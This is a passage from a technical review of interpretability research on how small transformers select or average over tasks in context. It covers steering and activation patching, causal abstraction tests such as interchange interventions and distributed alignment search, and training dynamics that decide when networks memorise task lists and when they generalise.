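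Steering gave a lower error than no edit even when every corner was assigned to the wrong task. This is probably because an unedited hidden state late in a sequence is near one corner, while the random targets are spread over the whole triangle, so moving the state to almost any interior point reduces the average error. Some of the drop from 0.233 to 0.062 therefore does not come from choosing the right mixture, and the wrong-corner results are a fairer baseline than the unedited network.

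The last row of the table shows that the later layers don't fully snap each blend to its most probable task. If they did, steering to the mixture and steering to that task's corner would produce the same output and equal errors, but the errors were 0.062 and 0.092. Some sharpening is still possible, because a network that averaged the edited weights perfectly would have an error of zero.

### Separate directions for familiar and new tasks

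A single network can also contain one route for recognising stored tasks and another for estimating new ones. Yan and colleagues tested this in their networks trained on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the sequences, and many rare tasks.

The researchers damaged each route in turn. In the first intervention, they subtracted a multiple of the hidden state's component in the plane of the three common task vectors. In the second, they did the same with a small set of directions outside that plane, which they had found by searching for the directions that mattered most on held-out rare tasks. They measured the damage as a share of the improvement that the network normally gets from the prompt, so 100% means that the benefit of the prompt is gone:

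| | Plane edited: common tasks | Plane edited: new tasks | Other directions edited: common tasks | Other directions edited: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

This pattern is called a double dissociation because each intervention harms one ability and largely spares the other. Editing the same number of random directions outside the plane did at most 3% damage. The figures are averages over middle layers. The separation disappears in the last layers, since both routes feed into the same prediction.

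The damage to common tasks is surprisingly large. Estimating a die's probabilities from the rolls in the prompt works for any die, including the three common ones. If the network had switched to this method when it lost the plane, it would have kept much of the benefit of the prompt. Apparently the network does not automatically switch to this method when the first one fails.

Damage above 100% means that the network predicted worse than it would have without any context, so the edit must have done more than delete information. For instance, subtracting more than the full component reverses its direction, which may point the network to the wrong task. The experiment still gives good evidence for two routes, but the size of each effect is therefore hard to interpret. The experiment also doesn't show how the network combines the routes when a prompt could come from either a common task or a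 new one.

### Steering the belief about a hidden cause

Mohammadpour and Franke tested whether an edited belief affects several predictions in a consistent way. Their training sequences consist of groups of three symbols, which represent a cause and its two effects. The cause is positive or negative with equal probability, and each effect has the same sign as the cause with probability p. The three symbols appear in random order, so the network sometimes has to predict the cause from its effects.

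There are three contexts, each with its own symbols and its own p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). If p is 0.8, one positive effect gives log-odds of 1.39 in favour of a positive cause, or a probability of 0.80. A second positive effect doubles the log-odds and raises the probability to 0.94. Two effects with opposite signs cancel out.

The researchers trained 45 two-layer networks. In one context per network, they removed the cause from training whenever it came after both effects. Each network could therefore learn to combine two effects only in the other two contexts.

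#### Finding where the evidence travels

The researchers patched the output of one attention layer at a time to find which part of the network carries the evidence. They used two runs whose final groups differed only in their latest symbol. The recovery score is the share of the difference in output scores that the patch reproduces, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

Only one attention layer mattered in each network, the first in 31 networks and the second in 14. Patching the other layer recovered almost nothing, and patching both did no better than patching the important one alone.

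That layer's recovery was still below 1 because the rest of the difference passed through the skip connection, the path by which the residual stream bypasses attention. Patching the skip connection alone recovered 0.469 of the difference, and Mohammadpour and Franke conclude that the two paths together account for all of it. That makes sense, because the latest symbol's vector is already in the residual stream before attention adds anything.

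#### Changing the belief

After the important attention layer, one direction in the residual stream encodes the model's estimate of the cause. The researchers shifted the activations along this direction by different amounts and measured the model's predictions for the cause and for the effect that had not yet appeared.

If the cause is positive with probability q, then by Bayes' rule the remaining effect is positive with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.8, this is 0.68. A network that first fixed the cause as positive and then predicted the effect would give 0.80. In the steered networks, the predictions for the cause and the effect closely followed Bayes' rule across the whole range of edits, and most closely in the context with p = 0.9.

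This is strong evidence that the predictions use a graded belief, but on ordinary prompts the value along the belief direction takes only three levels: one positive, one negative, and zero when the effects disagree. The value is the same for one positive effect as for two, although two should give twice the log-odds.

Most of the missing strength comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. The attention layer roughly averages the vectors of the symbols so far. The parts of these vectors that identify the cause and the two effects sum to zero, so the average of any two is half the size of the third and points the opposite way. The residual stream is therefore smaller after two effects than after one. The normalisation then divides it by a smaller number, so the belief has a larger effect on the output.

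In the context with the missing training examples, the residual stream shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts. The networks still combined the two effects in the right direction, but their log-odds fell short of the correct value.

### Blends that may not occur naturally

An edited hidden state can be unlike any that the network produces by itself. With three random chains, an even mixture is very rare late in a sequence, but the steering experiment by Yan and colleagues imposed random mixtures at every position. These mixtures are more plausible on short prompts, where natural hidden states also lie between the corners.

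The common-cause networks' outputs change smoothly under steering, even though the belief direction takes only three values without it. A smooth response therefore shows how later layers would handle intermediate values, but not that earlier layers ever produce them.

An experimenter can check artificial blends against a natural donor, which is a short prompt whose exact posterior is, say, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After the donor's task component is copied into another prompt with the same length and current symbol, the output should match both the corresponding mixture and the output for an artificial blend with the same weights. The same method would work for the circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced, using task vectors from the first few positions of a sequence.

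### Sharpening and repair in later layers

Later layers can also change the edited value before it reaches the output. Suppose an experimenter sets the weights on two tasks to 0.6 and 0.4, but the output implies weights of 0.69 and 0.31. The log-odds have doubled from 0.41 to 0.81, so the later layers have a sharpness of 2. The network as a whole could still average correctly if its earlier layers stored the log-odds at half their correct value.

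One check is to steer the network to many weights and plot the log-odds implied by the output against the log-odds set by the edit. As in the behavioural tests, the slope measures sharpness, but here only that of the later layers. Plotting the natural weights against the exact posterior gives the sharpness of the earlier layers, and the product of the two slopes is the sharpness of the whole network. In the middle layers of the three-task networks, the natural weights already follow the posterior closely, so if a network averages, its later layers should have a slope near 1. Yan and colleagues report the distance from the intended mixture, which does not show whether the remaining error comes from weights that are too sharp or too even.

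Later layers might also undo an edit by reading the original task from unedited positions. Editing every position, as in the steering experiment, makes this harder. An experimenter can check for it by measuring whether the task weights drift back towards their original values after each later layer. The two-layer circuit has no attention after the task vector, so it cannot read the sequence again.

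### Parallel paths

Patching one site can leave the same information intact elsewhere. In the common-cause networks, patching only the attention layer would have missed the evidence in the skip connection. Patching both paths together would test whether any other path matters, since recovery should rise to 1 if none does.

Steering has a similar weakness because it preserves everything outside the triangle's plane, which may include information about the original task. An experimenter could test for this by steering prompts from different chains, all ending in the same state, to the same mixture. The outputs should be identical, and any remaining dependence on the original chain would show that information about the task also reaches the output from outside the plane.

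Removing connections one at a time can also miss a path, because if two connections carry the same information, removing either one may barely change the output. Gibson and colleagues therefore also tested networks restricted to the traced connections. After minor changes to the traced circuits, these networks kept much of their performance, so the circuits account for most of it, though other paths may make smaller contributions.

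## Causal abstraction tests of select-then-execute

Swapping an activation can show that it affects a network's output, but several accounts of what the activation represents may predict the same change. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. A researcher writes down a small causal model, with named variables and a rule for computing each one, and claims that the network implements it. The claim is true if changing a variable in the small model always gives the same output as changing the matching part of the network. "Select-then-execute" is one such model, in which the network first selects a task and then runs only that task's procedure.

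### Interchange interventions

The usual way to change a variable is an interchange intervention, which needs two inputs, a base and a source. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, describe it as a pair of swaps:

1. In the causal model, run the base input, but give one variable the value it has on the source. Recompute everything that depends on it.
2. In the network, patch the activation at one site (a set of neurons or directions) from the source run into the base run.

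Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output agrees with the causal model's. For a language model, this usually means that the network's top answer matches the causal model's answer. Chang and colleagues point out that a high IIA supports the match on the tested pairs but does not prove that it holds in general.

A variable rarely has neurons to itself, so the researcher also has to find the right directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method for this, distributed alignment search. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k, and then edits the hidden state h as follows:

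h = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

The k columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors. The edit replaces the part of the hidden state that lies along them and keeps the rest. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network, to make the edited outputs match the causal model's outputs on a set of training pairs. The IIA is measured on new pairs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis.

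### Three causal models of the same task

For the task with slopes +1 and −1, three causal models are worth comparing:

| Model | Arrows | Output | After swapping K, p or g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | examples → K; K and x → output | K·x | The source's chosen slope, applied to the base's query |
| Averaging | examples → p; p and x → output | p·x + (1 − p)·(−x) | Both slopes applied to the base's query, in the source's proportions |
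| Gate | examples → g; x → a; x → b; g, a and b → output | g·a + (1 − g)·b | The base's two candidate answers, in the source's proportions |

Here K is either +1 or −1, and p is the posterior probability of slope +1. With more than two tasks, p becomes a list of weights. In the gate model, the network always computes both candidate answers, a = x and b = −x. The gate g may be graded, like p, or binary.

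A swap cannot distinguish p from another quantity that determines it, such as the sum of the products of inputs and outputs. If a network stored that sum and never computed a probability, the averaging model would still be a correct abstraction.

When the choice is between families, the swapped variable should carry only the procedure. For the base prompt (1, 0) → 2, (0, 1) → −1 with the query (3, 1), the two ridge regressions predict 4.95 and 4.0. If the source's examples differ and give the low-noise family a probability of 0.73, then after the swap the selection model predicts 4.95 and the averaging model 4.69. Both predictions use regression weights fitted to the base's examples, so a swap that also carried over the source's weights would fail this test.

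#### Testing for parallel procedures

Swapping only the gate can't show that a network runs every procedure, because a graded gate gives the same outputs as the averaging model and a switch gives the same outputs as the selection model. To show that the network runs every procedure, the experimenter has to swap a candidate answer.

The two-slope task is too simple for this test, because −x is a linear function of the query, and a search could find it in any network that represents the query. A better task has two rules on 16 symbols, "add 5" and "add 3". For the query 3 they give 8 and 6, and for the query 10 they give 15 and 13. Suppose the base run has the query 3, with a weight of 0.73 on "add 5" and 0.27 on "add 3". If a site holds the answer from "add 3", copying it from a run with the query 10 should move 0.27 of the probability from symbol 6 to symbol 13 and leave 0.73 on symbol 8.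 If the site held the query, the 0.73 would also move, from symbol 8 to symbol 15.

If the gate is a switch set to "add 5", copying the unused answer should change nothing. The experimenter would also have to swap the gate, using a source that favours "add 3", and the output should then become 13. A network that selects before it computes has no site that passes both tests.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, studied a language task with a similar structure. Each prompt contains a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and an instruction to follow or ignore the context. They argue that a successful model must extract an answer from the context, extract another from its stored knowledge, and decide between them. They built a separate set of prompt pairs to look for each step.

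A one-dimensional subspace in a single layer of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, found using ideas from distributed alignment search, controls which answer the model gives. The same subspace also controls the answer in versions of the model without this fine-tuning, even on prompts with no instruction. In models that do the task well, the two instructions correspond to two distinct values in the subspace. These values are consistent with a switch, but a graded gate would also take only two values here, because the instruction leaves the model nothing to infer.

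### Source prompts that separate the models

Most source prompts cannot distinguish selection from averaging. Suppose the base has five observations at x = 1 that average −0.5, and its query is x = 1. An averaging network normally predicts −0.99 here. The experimenter now copies the middle variable from a source that also has five observations at x = 1:

| Average of the source's observations | Posterior for slope +1 | Selection predicts | Averaging predicts |
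|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.02 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.10 |
| −0.1 | 0.27 | −1 | −0.46 |

With the clearest source, the predictions differ by 0.013, which is probably less than the network's own error. With a source whose posterior is 0.73, they differ by 0.54. Sources this ambiguous have to be built on purpose, because only about 4% of random five-observation prompts at x = 1 leave both slopes with a probability above 10%.

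The source should also have a different query from the base. If both queries were x = 1, the output would be 0.46 even if the experimenter had copied the source's finished prediction by mistake. With a source query of x = −2, the source's prediction is −0.92, so an output of 0.46 shows that the network applied the source's weights to the base's query. As with steering, repeating the swap on several bases would show whether task information bypasses the site.

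#### Why the top answer is not enough

Selection and averaging predict the same sign in every row of the table. If the network had to answer "positive" or "negative", and the researcher scored only the top answer, both causal models could reach an IIA of 100%, whichever one the network implements.

Averaging and selection do sometimes give different top answers. With coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.7, averaging makes tails the top answer when the posterior for the 0.7 coin is between 0.5 and 0.6, while selection makes it heads. This range is narrow, whereas a graded measure can use every ambiguous prompt. For regression, the measure can be the squared distance between the network's output and each model's prediction. If a network averages perfectly, the selection model's squared error is 0.29 for the source with a posterior of 0.73 and less than 0.0002 for the source with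 a posterior of 0.993. For symbols, the measure can be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's full output distribution and each model's.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) is a precedent for both parts of this design. It studies how language models retrieve paired items from a prompt, using pairs of prompts for which three mechanisms would give different answers. In its example, the base prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is about Tim. In the source prompt, Ann is listed second and paired with pie, and the question is about her. After the swap, a model that retrieves by position should answer "jam", one that looks up Ann should answer "ale", and one that follows a direct pointer to the source's answer should answer "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

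Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that language models mix the three mechanisms. Their combined causal model, scored on whole next-token distributions, reached 95% agreement. The source run was about to output "pie", so the result could have come from a copied answer, and they needed an additional experiment to confirm the pointer.

#### Fitting the directions fairly

Distributed alignment search needs target outputs, which come from the causal model under test. If a researcher trains R on the selection model's targets for ambiguous sources, the search may find directions that push the output towards 1, even if the network doesn't normally use them that way.

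One remedy is to fit R only on clear prompts, where all three models predict nearly the same output, and then test it on ambiguous ones. A poor result could mean that the fitted directions miss part of a graded variable. The researcher should therefore also fit R separately to each model's targets, using the same layer and number of dimensions each time, and compare the errors on new prompts.

A network's outputs without any swap limit what can be concluded from a swap. If they match the Bayesian average, a two-valued K is already ruled out, and the swap tests whether one site carries the weights that later layers use. If they look like selection, a swap from an ambiguous source gives 1 whether the site holds a discrete choice or a probability that later layers round off. Plotting the site's natural values on ambiguous prompts would help distinguish these two cases.

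### The closest published tests

No published experiment appears to have used ambiguous sources to compare these causal models on a task inferred from examples, so the design above is a proposal. The closest work is *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino et al., 2024), which compares an ordinary transformer with one that compresses the examples into a small vector and answers the query from that vector alone. The second design forces the network to separate inferring the task from carrying it out.

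They ran distributed alignment search on a task called Alchemy, in which the examples show how potions transform stones. The hidden rules have three parts, with 167,424 possible combinations. The source and base differed in one part, and the target was the correct answer after changing only that part. They searched for a ten-dimensional subspace that would produce this answer.

Changing one part of the rules often leaves the answer the same, so Mittal and colleagues adjusted the score:

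relative IIA = (IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the accuracy without a swap. If it were 0.6, an IIA of 0.8 would count as only 0.5.

The swaps produced correct answers in the network with the compressed vector but not in the ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer may have no separate variable for each part of the rules, or it may spread the information over many layers and positions. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that patching a single position fails to transfer the identity of an in-context task, which gives some support to the second explanation. A search at one position could therefore miss an existing task variable.

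The experiment shows that inferring the task correctly is not enough. The compressed vector usually contained the right hidden variables, but on unfamiliar tests this network did no better than the ordinary one. Replacing its learned answering stage with the true function improved its performance considerably. The experiment does not distinguish averaging from selection, because the targets came from the true rules, not from the posterior, and the score counted only the top answer.

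Yan and colleagues used a graded measure in their steering experiment, but they set the task weights by hand instead of copying them from ambiguous prompts, so the experiment was not an interchange test.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search assumes that a variable lies along straight directions. Some variables may not, so it is tempting to replace R with a nonlinear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under five assumptions:

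1. The set of possible inputs is countable.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. Every layer has hidden states that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the same task as the algorithm.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the hidden state still identifies the whole input, so a flexible enough map can send each combination of base and source to a hidden state that gives the desired answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

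In practice, too, a nonlinear map can fit an algorithm to a network that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With a nonlinear map, the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm to the model almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps fitted almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained. When the training and test sentences used different names, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low.

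In the two-slope task, selection and averaging always give the same sign, so if a researcher scored only the sign, a sufficiently flexible map could make both models fit. A graded measure makes this harder because at most one model can match the network's ordinary outputs on ambiguous prompts. It would also help to keep the map linear, test it on queries and posterior values not used in the search, and run the same search on an untrained network.

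### Spurious pathways

Even a linear map can find a variable that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Suppose someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. An alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb's number. Swapping the combined variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender.

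Sutter and colleagues' "parasite feature" requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can combine the two directions if the separation is clear enough. A similar proof covers pure rotations under stricter conditions.

They found such a feature in Llama-3.1-8B for a plausible hypothesis about addition. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to more than 9, so a 1 carries over to the tens. Swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not work reliably, but adding a linear map on two dimensions produced the expected changes. Removing those two dimensions from the hidden state lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model did not use the feature, but not proof, because models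 can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The group also moved hidden states across the whole two-dimensional space and mapped the resulting outputs. For a genuine feature, each class's natural hidden states lay in the region that produced that class's output. For the parasite features, the natural states differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other.

This could easily happen in the two-slope test, where some direction separates the prompts by slope and another raises or lowers the predicted number. At x = 1, adding 2 to the prediction turns −1 into 1, which looks like a change of slope. At x = −1, a base prompt with slope −1 gives a prediction of 1. The swap should lower this to −1, but adding 2 raises it to 3. The test should therefore use queries of different sizes and signs. The experimenter should also remove the fitted directions and check that the network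 can no longer distinguish the slopes.

### Different algorithms on different inputs

A network may follow one causal model on some prompts and another on the rest, and then neither causal model gets a high IIA. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found a similar problem in a GPT-2-small model they fine-tuned to add three numbers. The three numbers were separate up to layer 4, and the model had added them all by layer 11. Between those layers, every informative causal model was only partly accurate.

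Their solution is to divide the inputs among several causal models. For each candidate, a greedy search looks for the largest set of inputs on which its IIA stays above a chosen threshold. The candidate with the largest set is assigned those inputs, and the search repeats on the remainder. Inputs that fit no candidate go to a trivial model, which describes only the final answer and is always accurate. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. On a logic task with 64 inputs, single models explained at most about half of the inputs perfectly, and some combinations explained 75% or 88%.

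An intermediate IIA can also mean that the site holds a different variable from the one being tested. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-small to evaluate "(A and B) or C" and found a site that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78. They then linked each pair of inputs for which swaps worked in both directions and looked for densely linked groups. In the main group, "A and B" was almost always false, so the final answer almost always equaled C. A site that held only C would pass the test on those inputs.

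To check that the division is not an accident of the sample, Li and colleagues also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. On the retrieval task from *Mixing Mechanisms*, swaps based on position worked in both directions for only 24% of input pairs. A classifier that used the model's internal features picked out a subset of inputs with an IIA of 98%.

The natural hypothesis for task selection is that a network averages on ambiguous prompts and selects on clear ones. This combined model would score well even if the network always averaged, because averaging and selection give nearly the same predictions on clear prompts. At x = 1, the two predictions differ by less than 0.05 whenever the posterior for one slope is above 0.975. With a tolerance of 0.05, a search would assign all such prompts to selection, although averaging explains them just as well.

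## How task selection forms during training

The procedure a network learns depends on how many tasks it trains on and for how long. Raventós and colleagues showed this in 2023 using 8-layer transformers trained on linear regressions with 8 inputs. With a list of up to about 64 weight vectors, the networks matched the memorising predictor. With longer lists, they moved towards the generalising predictor, in this case ridge regression.

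For a fixed amount of training, the change was gradual. To locate a threshold, the researchers trained the networks on more sequences from the same list of tasks and checked which way the predictions moved. The extra training moved them away from ridge regression with 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, and toward it with 32,768 or more. The threshold was the same whether the researchers doubled the batch size or the number of steps.

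The networks with long lists predicted new tasks better than a predictor that blurs the stored vectors together, which suggests they were not just memorising in this blurred way. To build that predictor, the researchers replaced each stored vector with a cloud of nearby vectors and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The threshold grew slowly with the size of the problem, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 inputs to about 65,000 with 32. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

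### Four phases in Markov-chain networks

Networks trained on Markov chains also differ in which statistics they take from the prompt. This gives four possible strategies:

| | Using single-state frequencies | Using pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predict each state as often as it has occurred | Predict what has followed the current state so far |
| Memorising | Recognise a stored chain by how often it visits each state | Recognise a stored chain by its transitions |

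Two different chains can have the same single-state frequencies. For example, if one two-state chain switches state 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, both spend half their time in each state. Distinguishing them requires looking at pairs of neighbouring states.

Park and colleagues mapped the corresponding four phases of training in 2024. Gibson and colleagues reproduced them in two-layer transformers trained on lists of random ten-state chains. Every network began by predicting from single-state frequencies, without memorising anything. What happened next depended on the number of chains:

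- Below about 94 chains, the network began to memorise. It first recognised chains by their state frequencies and then, gradually, by their transitions.
- Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the network abruptly formed an induction head and generalised to new chains. With enough further training, it memorised the list after all.
- Above about 7,000 chains, the network should keep generalising however long it trains.

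The upper threshold of about 7,000 chains is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured how long networks generalised before their training loss fell below the lowest loss a generalising predictor can reach. This time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so halving the gap between K and 7,000 roughly quadruples it. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks eventually memorised, put the threshold nearer 5,000.

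The group attributes the upper threshold to limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the threshold rose roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to about 100 dimensions. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the threshold to a tenth, while making the encoder deeper barely changed it. Storing and looking up the transition matrices therefore seems harder for the network than telling the chains apart.

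### A race between two circuits

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a kinetic competition, in which the circuit that becomes useful first suppresses the other. Suppose the network's output combines two circuits, a and b:

output = ϑ · p_a + (1 − ϑ) · p_b

Here p_a and p_b are the probabilities that the circuits assign to the next state, and ϑ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. Training raises ϑ when circuit a assigns the correct state a higher probability than circuit b does. This weight also scales the training signal to each circuit. At ϑ = 0.9, circuit a's signal is multiplied by 0.9 and circuit b's by 0.1. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would have ended up more accurate.

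The number of chains matters because more chains take longer to memorise, while the induction head forms after about the same number of steps however many there are. Near the threshold, chance differences at the start of training should therefore determine whether the network first memorises the chains or forms an induction head. The group trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

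The researchers also changed how quickly each circuit was learned. When they slowed the learning of previous-state attention, which the induction head needs, the lower threshold roughly doubled. When they instead sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP the true identity of the chain, the threshold rose tenfold.

Slowing the induction head is a cleaner test than supplying the chain's identity, because it changes neither the architecture nor the loss that each solution can reach. Supplying the identity makes memorising simpler as well as faster, since the network no longer has to work out which chain it is seeing. An explanation based on the simplicity of the two solutions would therefore predict the same shift.

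### Why the induction head appears abruptly

The induction head has one part that copies the previous state and another that matches it with the current one, and neither is of much use alone. Gibson and colleagues studied how these parts form in a simplified attention-only transformer. Its training depends mainly on δ, the strength of the first layer's attention to the previous state, and β, the strength of the second layer's matching.

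Both start at zero. A rough calculation suggests that, near this point, the loss depends only on the product βδ. Changing one number would then have no effect while the other was zero, and making both negative would help as much as making both positive. A more careful calculation finds two weak effects that push both numbers up:

- A random ten-state chain is in the same state as two steps earlier 10.8% of the time on average, slightly more than the 10% expected by chance. A little extra attention to the previous state therefore improves the prediction, which raises δ.
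- States that tend to follow the current state often have a copy of it just before them. At those positions, the first layer's average over earlier states contains slightly more of the current state. Attending to them helps, which raises β.

Both numbers grow steadily while the loss barely changes. Once they are large enough, the exponential in the softmax amplifies their effect and the loss drops steeply. Neither push depends on how many chains are on the list, which fits the finding that the induction head takes about equally long to form for any number of chains above the lower threshold.

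To test the theory, the group randomly redrew the second-to-last state of every sequence, which removes the direct push on δ. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory also predicts that, for a network trained to predict only the final state, the plateau lengthens as N/log N, where N is the sequence length, so going from 256 to 1,024 states should make it about three times as long. A transformer without its first MLP followed this rule under simple gradient descent, but the theory does not cover all the effects of more complex optimisers and position encodings.

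### Generalising first and memorising later

With an intermediate number of training tasks, networks learn to handle new tasks and then lose the ability, a pattern called transient generalisation. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this in regression. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues examined it in two-layer networks in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). With 16 to 128 training tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks memorised the training tasks. With 362 or more, the networks approached ridge regression and stayed there. Those with 182 and 256 tasks ended up in between.

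The detour also affected predictions on familiar tasks. Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training and looked for the main directions in which they varied. One direction separated the memorising predictor from ridge regression. When networks were trained on very few tasks, their predictions moved straight towards the memorising predictor. With more tasks, the predictions curved further towards ridge regression before turning back.

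It is not obvious why training would find a solution with a higher loss and later abandon it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the balance between loss and complexity changes during training. In Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution after n samples is approximately the one with the smallest value of

n · loss + λ · log n

where λ, the local learning coefficient, is a measure of complexity that acts like an effective number of parameters. Suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises λ by 50. The simpler solution is then preferable up to about 55,000 samples, after which the lower loss outweighs the complexity. If the loss advantage were only 0.005, the change would come at about 117,000.

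The group estimated λ by measuring how much the loss rises when a trained network's weights move slightly. In networks that had memorised their lists, λ grew with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge-like networks at about the point where the detours begin, as the explanation requires. But λ stopped growing above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks had not fully memorised the longer lists. The formula also describes Bayesian inference over network weights, and it is unclear how closely gradient descent follows it.

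### The rational account

Wurgaft and colleagues used a similar trade-off to predict a network's outputs. They treat training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use, made by a learner that starts with a preference for simple ones. After N training steps on a list of D tasks, the predicted output is

w · M + (1 − w) · G, with w = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

where M and G are the outputs of the memorising and generalising predictors. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

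η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is than the generalising predictor's. The last term represents the memorising predictor's extra complexity. To calculate it, the researchers compress the code and data that each predictor needs, raise each predictor's compressed size to the power β, subtract the generalising predictor's result from the memorising predictor's, and multiply by log 2. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor. The loss term then grows with N, but more and more slowly, because the formula is based on the assumption that a network's loss falls as a power of training time.

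The three constants α, β and γ have to be fitted for each setting. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them on some combinations of training time and task diversity and tested the formula on others as well. It explained 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs for linear regression, and about as much for classification and for draws from urns. The weight w correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the networks' relative distance from the two predictors. Networks with wider MLPs memorised more, which the formula fitted with a smaller β.

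It also predicts when a network will switch from generalising to memorising. This happens when η = 0, at

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γ ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of extra complexity to loss advantage would quadruple the wait. Longer lists raise the complexity and shrink the loss advantage, so the wait should grow faster than the list. It did in the urn setting, although with the longest lists tested, the networks memorised more slowly than predicted.

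The weight w depends only on training and is the same for every prompt, so it is not a posterior given the prompt. A network that used the prompt to judge whether a task was familiar would rely more on the memorising predictor when the examples closely matched a training task. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, where this difference is hard to see.

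### Where the explanations disagree

All of these accounts predict memorisation with short lists and generalisation with long ones, so they can be distinguished by how learning speed affects the threshold, but not by the threshold's existence. Slowing the induction head moved the threshold in the Markov-chain networks, which would not happen if only the loss and complexity of the two solutions mattered. The split between runs at 94 chains also supports a race between the solutions, because the formula by Wurgaft and colleagues gives every run the same weight w. However, a race may matter less in the urn task, which does not need the abruptly forming circuit that the Markov-chain networks had.

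The accounts also differ on very long training. With a finite list, the memorising predictor always has at least a slightly lower loss, so the trade-off between loss and complexity implies that the network should eventually adopt it. In the account by Gibson and colleagues, a network without enough capacity never does. The evidence is mixed. Raventós and colleagues trained small 4-layer networks four times longer than usual, and the threshold stayed at about 3,000 tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their urn networks kept moving slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. Carroll and colleagues could not determine why their networks with long lists never moved away from ridge regression.

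#### Data per task and capacity

When the training mixture contains more tasks, each one also appears less often. Yan and colleagues separated this effect from limited capacity in their networks by training them on three common tasks and many rare ones. The rare tasks together made up a fixed share of the sequences, so adding more of them left less data for each. As the number of rare tasks grew, the networks shifted from recognising stored tasks to estimating new ones from the prompt. When the researchers kept the data per rare task constant, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. Widening the network from 32 to 512 dimensions only delayed the shift.

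Data per task does not fully explain the regression results, though. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks on 1,024 tasks for 500,000 steps and on 4,096 tasks for 2 million steps, which gave both 250,000 sequences per task. With 1,024 tasks, the networks came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away, while with 4,096 they kept approaching it. Capacity may have mattered, because making these small networks wider or deeper raised the threshold, although widening the larger networks had no effect on it.

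The networks that Yan and colleagues trained also learned in the opposite order from transient generalisation. They recognised stored tasks first and learned to estimate new ones later, probably because the three common tasks dominated the training data and were quick to memorise.

#### Changing the list during training

Changing the task list during training is another way to compare the explanations. In *Temporal Task Diversity*, Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) trained 8-layer transformers on lists of 2 to 4,096 regression tasks. In one experiment, every weight vector drifted slightly at each training step. In another, new vectors replaced the old ones at random times, up to 999 times per task. Both kinds of change lowered the threshold list length for generalisation, and faster change lowered it further.

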